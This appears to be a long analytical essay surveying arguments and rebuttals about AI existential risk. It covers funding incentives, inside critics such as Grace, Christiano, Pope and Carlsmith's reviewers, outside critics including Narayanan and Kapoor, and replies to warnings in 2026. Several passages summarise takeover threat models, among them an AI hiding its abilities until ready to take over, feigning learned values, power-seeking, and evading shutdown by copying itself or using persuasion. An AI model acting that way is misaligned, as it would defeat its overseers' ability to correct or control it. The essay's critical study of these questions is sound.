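Other disputes offer a comparison for people who find it suspicious that nobody was persuaded. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study whether anyone had changed their beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*, Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues (2024) ask whether a similar project on another divisive subject would give similar results. Answering that would require running one.

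### Did the money or the belief come first?

Among the leading funders, belief mostly came before the money. Karnofsky began to advocate funding work on AI risk only after he had changed his mind about the risk. The Future Fund chose its priorities because its staff already thought AI was likely to transform the world.

Money may still have affected the beliefs of those who received it. A researcher whose salary depends on AI being dangerous has a reason not to look too hard for flaws in the argument. The paid discussions are only weak evidence against such an effect, because participants were paid for their time whatever they concluded, and a few weeks' wages are a much smaller influence than a career. The collapse of FTX would make a better test. It cut off many people's funding at once, so someone could check whether they became less worried than similar people whose funding continued.

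The simplest explanation is that money raises output without changing many minds. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 readers, the 100 who are convinced write 20 texts and the other 900 write 9. If a funder pays the convinced to write twice as much, there are 40 texts for the argument and 9 against, so the share in favour rises from 69% to 82% even though nobody has changed their mind. If the funder instead paid the unconvinced to write twice as much, there would be 20 texts for and 18 against.

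If money explains the imbalance, sceptics should write more when they are paid, and the 2023 contest and the follow-up study suggest that they do. This would also explain why so little of what they wrote persuaded anyone, because paying for more arguments doesn't make them better. But money can't explain the whole imbalance. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated before this funding existed, and a tenured philosopher doesn't need a grant to write a paper about Carlsmith.

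Since Coxon's resignation in September 2026, some commentators have pointed to another kind of payment. Big Technology, a newsletter about the industry, says people can now build a good career on speaking out against AI companies, with podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at groups that lobby against AI. It adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings, and it rejects the idea that they are marketing for the companies, since they could lead to pauses in building data centres and hurt the companies' plans to go public. That seems right, though a warning that damages a company can still help the departing employee who gives it.

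These rewards go mainly to people who are already prominent or have just left a famous company. They can't explain the earlier literature, because no such book deals existed then. They may matter more from now on. A former employee who says AI might kill everyone will get more interviews than one who says a step in an argument is doubtful.

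## Can critics inside the AI safety community stand in for outsiders?

Inside critics can stand in for outsiders on only some questions. The people they criticise usually read their work and reply, but most inside critics still think the risk is serious.

Much of what people cite as the best case against AI risk arguments comes from inside the AI safety community. In one online forum thread about counterarguments, a reader listed eleven good ones, including pieces by Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Quintin Pope. Another reader replied that every author on the list believed AI was an extinction-level threat, and that they had seen no good argument that it wasn't.

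### Garfinkel on the classic arguments

Ben Garfinkel told 80,000 Hours that the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny, and he raised specific doubts about them. Those arguments rest largely on three ideas: that an AI system's abilities could grow very quickly, that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal (the orthogonality thesis), and instrumental convergence. It is hard to get from these abstract claims to conclusions about real systems. For example, the orthogonality thesis is about which goals are possible, not which ones developers are likely to produce. Garfinkel later wrote that he doubted instrumental convergence as usually stated, and that developers might find it easy to select systems that don't seek power. Both doubts are about the second premise, that very powerful AI would destroy humanity.

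*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* introduces 80 minutes of video answering Garfinkel's 158-minute interview. Another defender replied that the classic ideas were right but people had applied them too literally, and that newer versions of the argument supply the missing premises. Garfinkel's general worry about such repairs was that if the community had only recently noticed problems with the old arguments, it should also doubt its ability to judge the new ones.

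At least one listener lowered their estimate of the chance that AI would go from modest to overwhelming ability in under six months, from 10–30% to 5–20%. A commenter on the video reply knew that Garfinkel had been writing up more of his case, but not whether he was still working on it.

### Grace on the gaps

*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) divides the argument into three claims: superhuman AI systems will pursue goals, their goals will be bad, and they will be able to overpower humanity. Grace lists gaps in each, and says she may well think somebody can fill a particular gap even if she doesn't know how.

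Grace's main doubt about the first claim is that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, has a reason to control anything that might help. But no physical system is a perfect maximiser, because the calculations required are intractable. Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could reliably tidy a house without ever looking for strange new ways to do it. Companies may want systems that pursue goals in this weak sense, and they have a reason to avoid anything closer to a maximiser, because small errors in its instructions would be expensive.

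On the second claim, she disputes Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile. He had argued that a machine with every human value except a dislike of boredom might repeat one pleasant moment forever. Grace compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Programs that learn to draw faces from many photographs almost never leave out the nose, so a system that learned our values from many examples might make only small errors. She allows for one exception, which is the case many believers worry about most: a system that only pretends to have learned our values and could want almost anything.

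Grace also questions whether intelligence brings power. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can buy drinks from across the oceans. People are powerful mainly because they share and accumulate discoveries, so a machine somewhat smarter than one person shouldn't be able to outdo a whole society. She notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. But she guesses that AI systems would be better than people at absorbing humanity's knowledge and at coordinating, so this objection is mainly a reason to doubt a sudden takeover by a few machines.

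For each gap, she describes what the world might look like if that gap mattered, which makes her doubts easier to check than most. In one description, customers mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs without pursuing goals. AI agents are now common, so that description fits less well than it did in 2022. Her question about how strongly a system must pursue a goal before it becomes dangerous is still open.

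Two published replies go through her post claim by claim. In *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue that existing work already answers her points or that a slight change to the argument avoids them. Changing an argument in response to criticism is legitimate, but the critic then has to start again on the new version. In *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a writer who found all three claims likely checks each of her objections for a reason to change their mind. An outside critic would seldom get two such careful replies.

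### Christiano's 27 disagreements

In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, answered with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. The first agreement is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently disempowering humanity, which makes the post hard to present as a rebuttal of the AI risk argument.

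Christiano's disagreements are mostly about how the danger would develop. Yudkowsky says that people must align a sufficiently powerful system on the first try. Christiano accepts this, but thinks researchers can learn a lot beforehand from experiments and failures. He also doubts that an AI system would hide its abilities until it was ready to take over, because training favours systems that do impressive things. He expects that before any system could build molecular machines, others would have done something slightly less impressive, and people would have noticed.

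Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better analogy for training than human evolution is, because breeders deliberately shape what they get. He thinks that if people bred humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, they would probably succeed, at least up to current human abilities. He also expects people to be able to check an AI system's research, because in almost every field checking a solution is much easier than finding one.

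Christiano warns that he states most of his disagreements without argument, so many of them are single objections rather than detailed rebuttals. His overall complaint is that Yudkowsky "makes confident assertions that are much stronger than anything suggested by actual argument". This is a criticism of Yudkowsky's near-certainty, and someone who put the risk at 10% could accept all of it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano himself put the risk at about 10%, and acknowledged that many people who care about AI risk put it higher. He still thought work on AI risk was worthwhile. If a well-prepared field could cut the risk from 10% to 5%, and one more researcher could achieve a thousandth of that reduction, they would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 20,000.

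Yudkowsky replied in the comments. Christiano had written that developers might build powerful systems by training them to imitate human thought. Yudkowsky agreed that they could, but said that in the limit the result would be a powerful optimiser that had worked out how to imitate people. Christiano answered that what matters is when this happens, and that existing language models seemed to get their problem-solving ability from imitation, rather than the other way round. He said he would start at even odds and asked Yudkowsky for an argument that would change his estimate. Christiano withdrew part of one of his 27 points after another commenter persuaded him it was wrong.

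Exchanges like this can correct mistakes quickly because both sides know the material, but they can also leave an onlooker wondering what is at stake. One reader of Christiano and Yudkowsky's other discussions observed that both men thought AI companies should try much harder to avoid disaster, and that they seemed to disagree mainly about what the world would look like shortly before the end.

### Pope and the insiders' language

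Quintin Pope, who calls himself an alignment insider, disagrees more strongly. His *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) answers a podcast in which Yudkowsky said AI was nearly certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5%. He argues that human values are less complicated than Yudkowsky thinks, and that current training methods can teach them to AI systems. His prize-winning essay on the "sharp left turn" also disputes the claim that alignment is very difficult.

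Pope wrote the post partly because optimists tended not to engage with the pessimists' specific arguments. He cites Robin Hanson's explanation, which applies to any small group with a surprising belief. The group's members develop their own language, and most sceptics never learn it, so they object on general grounds that the belief is implausible. If Hanson is right, outsiders will write few detailed rebuttals even if the group is wrong, and the critics who know the language will mostly be members.

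Pope wrote in the community's own terms, but Yudkowsky didn't reply in full and asked him for one strong point to answer. Some readers thought this reasonable, since Yudkowsky has debated many critics at length. Others asked why anyone should bother to learn the arguments if this was the response. Another reader pointed out that Pope seemed to assume developers would try to build well-behaved systems, and asked what would happen if somebody deliberately rewarded bad behaviour.

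### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

Open Philanthropy solicited the most orderly set of inside critiques. It sent reviewers a draft of Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, and Carlsmith (2021) published their comments with his responses in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The reviewers included Garfinkel, Nate Soares, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several academic philosophers, among them Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad. An academic economist also wrote a review but declined to make it public in that format.

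Carlsmith asked reviewers to estimate the probability of each of his six steps, assuming the previous ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of catastrophe by 2070. Two of the lowest sets of estimates were as follows.

| Step | Garfinkel | Another reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful planning systems are possible and affordable | 30% | 25% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% |
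| Aligned systems are much harder to build than tempting misaligned ones | 15% | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 50% | 65% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost power | 30% | 20% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 75% | 50% |
| All six | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Neither reviewer thinks any step is close to impossible, but their moderate doubts multiply to a risk about a tenth of Carlsmith's own estimate, which was roughly 5% according to *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of his report. Rapid progress since 2021 makes Garfinkel's 30% for the first step look low. But even if he had been certain of that step, his other figures would have given a total of only 1.4%, because most of his doubt is about alignment and whether failures would spread. The other reviewer thought AI systems that nobody corrected would probably have only subtly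 wrong values, and possibly better ones than ours.

Other reviewers thought the report too optimistic. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's 'Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?'*, objected that multiplying six probabilities assumes disaster happens only if many things go wrong, when safety may instead require many things to go right. A year later Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, so the reviews that gave lower estimates evidently didn't bring his down for long.

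The reviews made disagreements easy to compare, but everyone had to use Carlsmith's six steps. A critic who thought the steps were the wrong way to describe the future could say so in the comments, but could only fill in the table as given or leave it blank.

At least two of the reviewers later wrote papers on the same question. Tarsney's 2025 paper and Thorstad's 2026 paper both examine instrumental convergence. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad also sets out five problems with mathematical results that people cite in its support, including those of Soares and Alex Turner. Being asked to read an argument carefully may lead someone to write a detailed rebuttal years later, though Thorstad and Tarsney might have written theirs anyway.

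### Twenty-two sceptical effective altruists

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, interviewed 22 members who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or thought the movement gave AI too much attention. He recruited them on Reddit, Facebook and Slack with an invitation that asked for sceptics, so the interviews don't show how common their views are. He also did not count how often each argument came up.

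These people were inside the movement but mostly not inside the AI safety community. About 60% had spent 50 hours or less on the subject in their whole lives, and 55% didn't work with AI at all. Their objections often sound like those of outside critics:

- One thought that success at statistical learning didn't show that superintelligence was close, because evolution had given people something else that nobody had identified.
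- Another wanted evidence that an AI had actually killed people, and doubted there would ever be any.
- Several suspected the movement's motives. One said that researchers gain prestige from the problem and would find it hard to admit that it was less serious than they had claimed.
- Another feared that the idea could become a way for rich countries to put their own concerns first.

Some of the objections contradict one another. Some interviewees thought alignment was easy, while others thought it was impossible, although impossibility would give little reason to worry less. One said that if AI safety were a serious issue, more people would say so. This is an argument from silence, with the same weakness as the believers' version. Others trusted the "amazing people" already working on the problem to solve it.

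Trötzmüller had studied AI safety for about 150 hours. He found only a few of the arguments convincing and didn't meaningfully change his position. He suggested treating each objection as a hint about how to communicate the case for AI safety better, and proposed a website modelled on one that answers doubts about climate change. A commenter replied that climate scientists broadly agree, while AI experts don't, and that it would be better to find out first which objections were strong.

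Another commenter thought that interviewing people with more exposure to the arguments would have been a better way to find good counterarguments. That is probably right, but people who have read a great deal will tend to raise objections they learned from the literature.

### Where the objections differ

Inside critics mostly accept that the argument's steps are the right questions and dispute the probabilities, while outside critics more often reject the questions. The division isn't exact, because Thorstad's work is more like Garfinkel's than Emily Bender's, and the effective altruists sound more like outsiders than like Christiano. The kind of objection a critic makes seems to depend more on how much of the literature they have read than on which group they belong to.

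Insiders have developed part of the outsiders' doubts about intelligence. Grace's example of a Stone Age genius suggests that individual intelligence brings less power than the argument assumes. But she takes superhuman AI systems as given and asks what they could do. None of these inside critics has developed Jordan's complaint that superintelligence is science fiction, Braga and Logan's denial that computers can outdo human intelligence, or the interviewee's idea that machines lack some unknown ingredient. That last objection has become harder to make since 2022, because one interviewee's examples of what computers couldn't do included answering complex or nuanced questions, which they now often can.

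Inside critics and outsiders disagree more directly about evidence. Many outsiders distrust abstract arguments about machines that don't exist yet. Christiano criticises Yudkowsky for reasoning without new evidence and for not making predictions that others could check. But he also expects companies to be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures wouldn't force them to fix the problem in time. He therefore thinks people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning. An outsider may reply that careful reasoning about new technology has a poor record. Both positions have merit, but an inside critic who has already accepted Christiano's is unlikely to argue for the outsider's.

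In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offers vague theoretical arguments, parables and analogies where readers would expect evidence. They are hard to place as insiders or outsiders, because they know the community's writing but are responding to its accusation that they are helping to destroy the world.

No inside critic discussed here has developed the framing objection, that companies and their critics both benefit from talk of extinction while other harms go unnoticed. Christiano mentions something close to it, but as a problem for his own side. He says there are strong social and political pressures to talk about how AI affects existing conflicts and shifts power, and that these pressures probably won't ease. A sociologist might study why one group sees a distraction where the other sees the main subject. The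 missing objection matters less to readers who only want to know whether the risk argument is sound than to readers who want to know what governments should attend to.

### How far insiders can be trusted to object

Relying on insiders is easiest to justify when judging the argument's individual steps. They know which version of the argument people currently defend, and can't easily be dismissed for misunderstanding it. Some of them also write down the sceptical case for its own sake. AI Impacts, which Grace helped found, has published a list that pairs arguments for AI risk with selected counterarguments. One argument is that AI may give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic. The counterargument is that this is true of anything that empowers people, so it doesn't show AI is unusually dangerous.

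But insiders don't always publish their doubts. In the comments on Christiano's post, one researcher said he had privately written a list of his disagreements with Yudkowsky, and that eleven of them matched Christiano's. "Why privately?!" Yudkowsky asked, and wondered whether people were afraid to disagree until Christiano did. Another commenter said that many people had concluded from Yudkowsky's posts that they should keep quiet because they couldn't think correctly about such issues. A third hadn't published his document on shard theory because he feared that readers of a half-clear version would dismiss the idea for good.

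Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* began similarly. He thought people overrated Yudkowsky's record of predictions, wrote some notes and did nothing with them. He published only after Yudkowsky wrote that everyone was virtually certain to die soon, a view Garfinkel thought wrong and damaging.

These are a handful of cases, but they show that insiders leave rebuttals unwritten for some of the same reasons outsiders do. They also suggest that more people shared the views in Christiano's list than signed it. Both men had read the same posts and worked in the same small field, so they didn't arrive at the eleven matching points independently.

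Some insiders leave the community. Turner left LessWrong but continues to argue about AI risk in public, and he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. Someone who left because they had come to think the risk was negligible would probably write about something else. Inside critics are therefore a good source of objections to particular steps in the argument, but a poor guide to how low a well-informed person's estimate could reasonably be.

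## Did the supply of rebuttals grow after 2023?

The number of detailed rebuttals from outside critics has grown since 2023, mostly through philosophy journals and one long essay by two computer scientists. Nobody seems to have counted them systematically, so it is hard to say by how much, or whether the number grew faster than the literature they answer. The paragraphs below cover the critics' main contributions roughly in order and identify which step of the AI risk argument each one disputes, if any.

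### Short statements and short replies

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training more powerful systems for six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Neither text laid out the argument step by step, and most replies were also brief. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* collects several. The roboticist Noel Sharkey blamed many of the risks on "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". A *Nature* editorial in June asked people to stop talking about a future doomsday when AI was already doing harm. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies those harms, saw the warnings as a diversion by people investing heavily in AI.

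That same month the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, staged a debate on whether AI research poses an existential threat. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that it does, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. Before the debate, about two-thirds of the audience sided with Bengio and Tegmark, and nearly as many did afterwards.

Mitchell later gave the newspaper El País one of her reasons. She didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values, such as that killing everyone is wrong. The usual answer is that a machine can understand our values without sharing them. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon had already published a fuller version of her thought in a journal in 2022. They argued that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. To surpass us at everything, a machine needs general intelligence,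 which would presumably include the ability to think about its own goals. But the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal uses a narrower sense, skill at achieving whatever one wants. Believers can reply that enough of the narrow skill would be dangerous by itself.

In July 2023 the magazine Noema published an essay by Blake Richards and three colleagues that went further than most rebuttals. They argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, so it would try to preserve us, much as we need the plants that make our oxygen. It could manage without us only in a fully automated economy, they wrote, and we could change course at many milestones on the way there. This is a checkable reason to doubt that misaligned machines would wipe us out. But people keep plants alive without giving them any say, so this dependence wouldn't rule out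 humans permanently losing control.

### The fight over a California bill

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta, and some investors and academics opposed it. Most opponents said the bill would burden companies, slow innovation, or hurt universities and people who release their models openly. LeCun attacked the reason for the bill by calling existential risk an illusion, but that is a dismissal rather than a detailed rebuttal.

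Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September for similar reasons. Swoboda and colleagues report in *Examining Popular Arguments* that he cited the burden on the state's AI companies and the global competition they face. He also objected that a law about the biggest models would overlook smaller, specialised ones that might be equally or more disruptive.

None of this conflicts with Carlsmith's six steps. Someone sure that AI could destroy humanity might still think SB 1047 was a bad way to prevent it, and Newsom's last objection suggests the bill covered too little of the danger.

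The companies didn't rebut the argument behind the bill, but this is probably only weak evidence that the argument is sound. A good rebuttal would have helped them against every later bill of the kind, but a governor can reject a bill for its cost without forming any opinion about superintelligence, and lobbyists tend to choose whichever argument needs the least explaining. Suppose the companies would have led with a good-looking rebuttal 10% of the time if the argument were unsound and 5% of the time if it were sound. The lack of one would then raise a 50% belief that the argument is sound to about 51%.

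Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, criticised the use of AI risk estimates in policy rather than the argument for the risk itself. Their July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that these estimates have no sound basis because there is no record of similar events to extrapolate from, no tested theory to derive a figure from, and no way to check whether the people making the estimates are good at predicting extinction. The criticism is careful, but it counts against a sceptic's 0.1% as much as a believer's 50%.

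### Three popular arguments, rebuilt and tested

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* came out in the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* in November 2025. Torben Swoboda and six co-authors take the three sceptical arguments they consider most popular in the media, rewrite each as premises and a conclusion, and test it. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the team isn't neutral, but readers can check its reasoning.

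The distraction argument says that talk of extinction has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate the debate about policy.
- It lets companies frame the discussion around future risks.
- It leads politicians to legislate for future systems.

These effects supposedly distract from the harm AI does today. For each one, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anybody. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation than talk of extinction. Governor Newsom signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes in the month he vetoed SB 1047. Google searches for AI ethics rose or held steady while extinction was in the news. They conclude that the distraction argument lacks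 empirical support, though they accept that some trade-offs between present and future risks are real.

This evidence shows that attention to present harms didn't collapse, but not how much attention they would have received otherwise, because interest in almost everything about AI was growing.

According to the argument from human frailty, AI could destroy humanity only through human failings, such as recklessness, malice or poor regulation. On this view, we already have good reasons to reduce those failings, so there is little need to devote many resources to scenarios in which machines take over. Swoboda and colleagues answer with a dilemma about a case in which researchers carelessly hand their work over to AI agents and disaster follows. If that doesn't count as human frailty, some of the danger has another source. If it does, so does nearly every technological disaster, and advice to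 reduce frailty is empty until somebody identifies which failings matter. Identifying them may require studying the takeover scenarios.

According to the checkpoints argument, people would have several chances to stop a dangerous machine. Pinker's version was that if the threat is a doomsday computer, we shouldn't build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice what was happening and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use. Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints would help little once a superintelligence exists, because it would be better than people at hacking and persuasion, could copy itself to other machines, and would expect us to try to switch it off. They find the earlier checkpoint, deciding whether to build it, more promising. But that checkpoint works only if people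 recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree to stop, and the AI companies ignored the 2023 pause letter when much less was at stake.

Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining superintelligence as something far better than people at almost everything. People who ask why we couldn't switch it off are probably thinking of earlier systems, capable enough to misbehave but not to get away with it. Christiano, who thinks the risk is serious, expects a period with such systems. We can't learn from a definition how long that period would last or whether people would use it well.

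Swoboda and colleagues also say that hardly any scholarly publications develop a rigorous case against the risk argument, and they name Müller and Cannon as an exception. Their preprint cites a blog post in which Thorstad makes the distraction argument, but it doesn't cite his journal article against the singularity hypothesis or a paper by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow on instrumental convergence, though both were already public. If seven people writing about this gap in the literature missed these papers, a casual reader probably would too.

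### Philosophers on particular steps

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes recursive self-improvement. He argues that ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Sustaining Moore's law, for example, takes many times more researchers than it did in the early 1970s. He adds that the slowest-improving part of the process can stall progress, and that chips face physical limits. He concludes that the arguments for accelerating growth need much stronger evidence than their defenders have offered. Defenders reply that if AI systems do the research, the number of researchers can grow very quickly too. Concern about AI also doesn't depend on unlimited growth, since a short burst that left machines well ahead of us would be enough.

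In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if its desires had been picked at random. He finds that it would lean slightly towards keeping its present desires and towards options that leave less to chance or give it more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, which includes acquiring resources. So instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the idea that catastrophe is the default outcome. The limitation is that training shapes an AI system's desires, so they won't be random, and the danger could be smaller or larger than in Gallow's model.

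Svarc, whose objection to the power-seeking step resembles Thorstad's, also checked a paper about systems that learn the wrong goal, which Cappelen and his co-authors cite. In one of its examples, a language model learned to ask the user at least one question before working out a sum, even when it already had every number it needed. The paper's researchers say that their examples reveal little about how often the problem occurs in practice, since they built many of them on purpose.

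The papers by Thorstad and Tarsney on power-seeking came out in 2025 and 2026. All these philosophers answer particular written arguments, and they mostly conclude that a step is unproven, which is a weaker claim than that it is false.

### A rival account

In April 2025 the Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, the best-known attempt by outside critics to give a full alternative picture of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, and reject the idea that it is a separate species of superintelligent being.

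*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) restates the thesis that AI's effects on the world will arrive slowly even if the models improve quickly. Companies have to turn models into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast the effects can arrive. Because benefits and risks come from using AI and not from developing it, people have many chances to shape them. A system that improved its own design would face the same limits, since most of them lie outside the system. That is why Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss recursive self-improvement.

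They think that people can control AI systems without first solving the alignment problem, and that doing so isn't particularly hard. They regard superintelligence as incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition, because human ability comes largely from our tools, which include AI. They also made testable predictions, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and that it would not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

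This account drew long replies from believers in AI risk. One came from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes its makers within a few years. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. It argues that the boldest users, not the most cautious ones, set the pace of adoption. Hospitals may take decades to approve a prediction tool, but many doctors already ask a chatbot about their patients without waiting for approval. The actors that matter most in its scenario are AI companies, governments and armies, and little stops a company from using its own latest model. In response to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent concept, it cites a joke paper that uses the same reasoning to prove that no machine could be larger than a human, since "large" might mean height, weight or volume.

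Both sides cite doctors' use of AI as evidence about adoption. AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most doctors used AI, often for jobs such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The surveys evidently asked different questions. But the risk argument doesn't depend much on adoption in hospitals, because a system could in principle gain dangerous power from inside one company, and slow adoption elsewhere would then offer little protection.

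Narayanan and Kapoor declined to give a point-by-point answer to Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures reply. They said the two sides had different worldviews overall and would keep talking past each other. They preferred moderated conversations, had taken part in eight to ten within a year, and were writing a joint statement with the AI 2027 team about what both sides agreed on. They may be right that live conversation works better, but anyone who reads only the written exchange will see six disputed claims and a refusal to go through them.

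They also deny that they are sceptics. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that threats to humanity's existence are "valid things to worry about", and that he is glad people study them (Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*), so it would be a mistake to count him as someone who thinks the risk is zero. He disagrees over whether the changes will take years or decades.

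The essay reached a wide audience. Its writers call it the most influential thing either has done, though Prospect thought it "much less hyped" than the frightening predictions it opposed. It also prompted other alternatives, such as Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology*. A year later, *AI Is Not Normal Technology* repeated many points from the AI Futures Project's earlier reply, which its writer discovered only after posting. Believers in AI risk seem ready to answer a long alternative when somebody offers one.

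### Reviewing a bestseller

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave reviewers a single short book to answer in September 2025. Some rejected it outright. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker complained that it offered assertion and analogy instead of scientific evidence, and Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu made the same complaint. In New Scientist, Jacob Aron found its arguments superficially appealing but fatally flawed.

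A book review leaves little room to examine an argument in detail. The title was also easy for reviewers to criticize, because it expresses near-certainty, and one good reason for doubt is enough to refute that.

### Replies to the warnings of September 2026

Coxon's resignation brought a second wave of short replies. His posts drew more than 170 million views within days. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, returned to the distraction argument less than a year after Swoboda and colleagues found it unsupported. She objected that framing AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption means ignoring data centres and AI weapons.

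In an essay for Prospect, Philip Ball finds it odd that a 27-year-old junior researcher set off a panic by repeating warnings that Bostrom had made in 2014, and he is dismayed that hardly anybody asked where the claims came from. Journalists assumed that the people who build the technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions the rest of us can't understand, and that it now believes the myth.

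This is a fair answer to anyone who believed in the danger because insiders did, since a critic can reasonably ask how the insiders would know.

Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, asked the same about the numbers in *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*. He compared the researchers' estimates of extinction to late-night talk in a student dormitory, and thought most of the researchers knew very little about the fields they expected the disaster to come from. But he also warned left-leaning critics not to dismiss the matter reflexively. He quoted Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, who thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon but found his account of the companies plausible and disturbing.

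The most developed reply that autumn to a step of the argument was *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), written just after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical manuscripts by its systems. He grants that AI will outperform people at more and more intellectual tasks, and that existing programs can already improve parts of their own software, but denies that this comes close to a self-sustaining process. He compares it with the attempt to create life from simple chemicals, where after seventy years chemists can produce many of the components but can't make them sustain one another. AI systems also work towards objectives that people set, and he asks what objective could have led a machine from Newton's physics to general relativity.

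The comparison has a weakness, because life did arise from chemistry without anyone designing it. The failure of laboratories to repeat this shows that it is hard, not impossible. Klainerman also spends much of his essay on consciousness, bodily experience and whether mathematical objects are real, though the danger doesn't depend on these. He says little about the second premise, except that reliable behaviour is a practical engineering challenge and that the fear of losing control arises from the ambition to build superintelligence. But he states the opposing mechanism fairly and says where he thinks it fails.

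Others wrote about the believers themselves. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a New York Times essay, places Coxon in a series of heralds of doom, with climate activists and those who raised the early alarm over Covid. The essay accepts that some of these fears will prove better founded than others but gives no way to tell which. Thezvi's *AI #189*, a newsletter that takes the warnings seriously, describes the main strategy against them in October as attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists. This is an opponent's description, but Klainerman approvingly quotes one example, in which the technology executive Shyam Sankar compares such people to Lenin's vanguard. The longest answer by a famous sceptic, Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), came out of his exchange with Alexander.

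### More rebuttals, but perhaps not a better balance

| Replies | What they mainly dispute | Level of engagement |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* and Gebru, 2023 | How much attention extinction deserves | Dismissal |
| Richards and colleagues, 2023 | That a superintelligence would want us gone | Single objection, at length |
| Most opponents of SB 1047, 2024 | The bill | None |
| Gallow, Svarc, Tarsney and Thorstad, 2024–26 | Power-seeking and self-improvement | Detailed rebuttal |
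| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | How fast AI changes the world, and whether people can control it | Rival account |
| Ball in Prospect, 2026 | Whether to trust the people giving the warning | Dismissal |
| Marcus, 2026 | When it might happen | Single objection |
| Klainerman, 2026 | Recursive self-improvement | Detailed rebuttal of one step |

The table lists only the better-known replies in English, so it isn't a representative sample. It does suggest that the most detailed replies have tended not to get the most publicity. Except for Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics who went into most detail wrote mainly for other academics, while those with large audiences mostly argued about attention, trust or timing.

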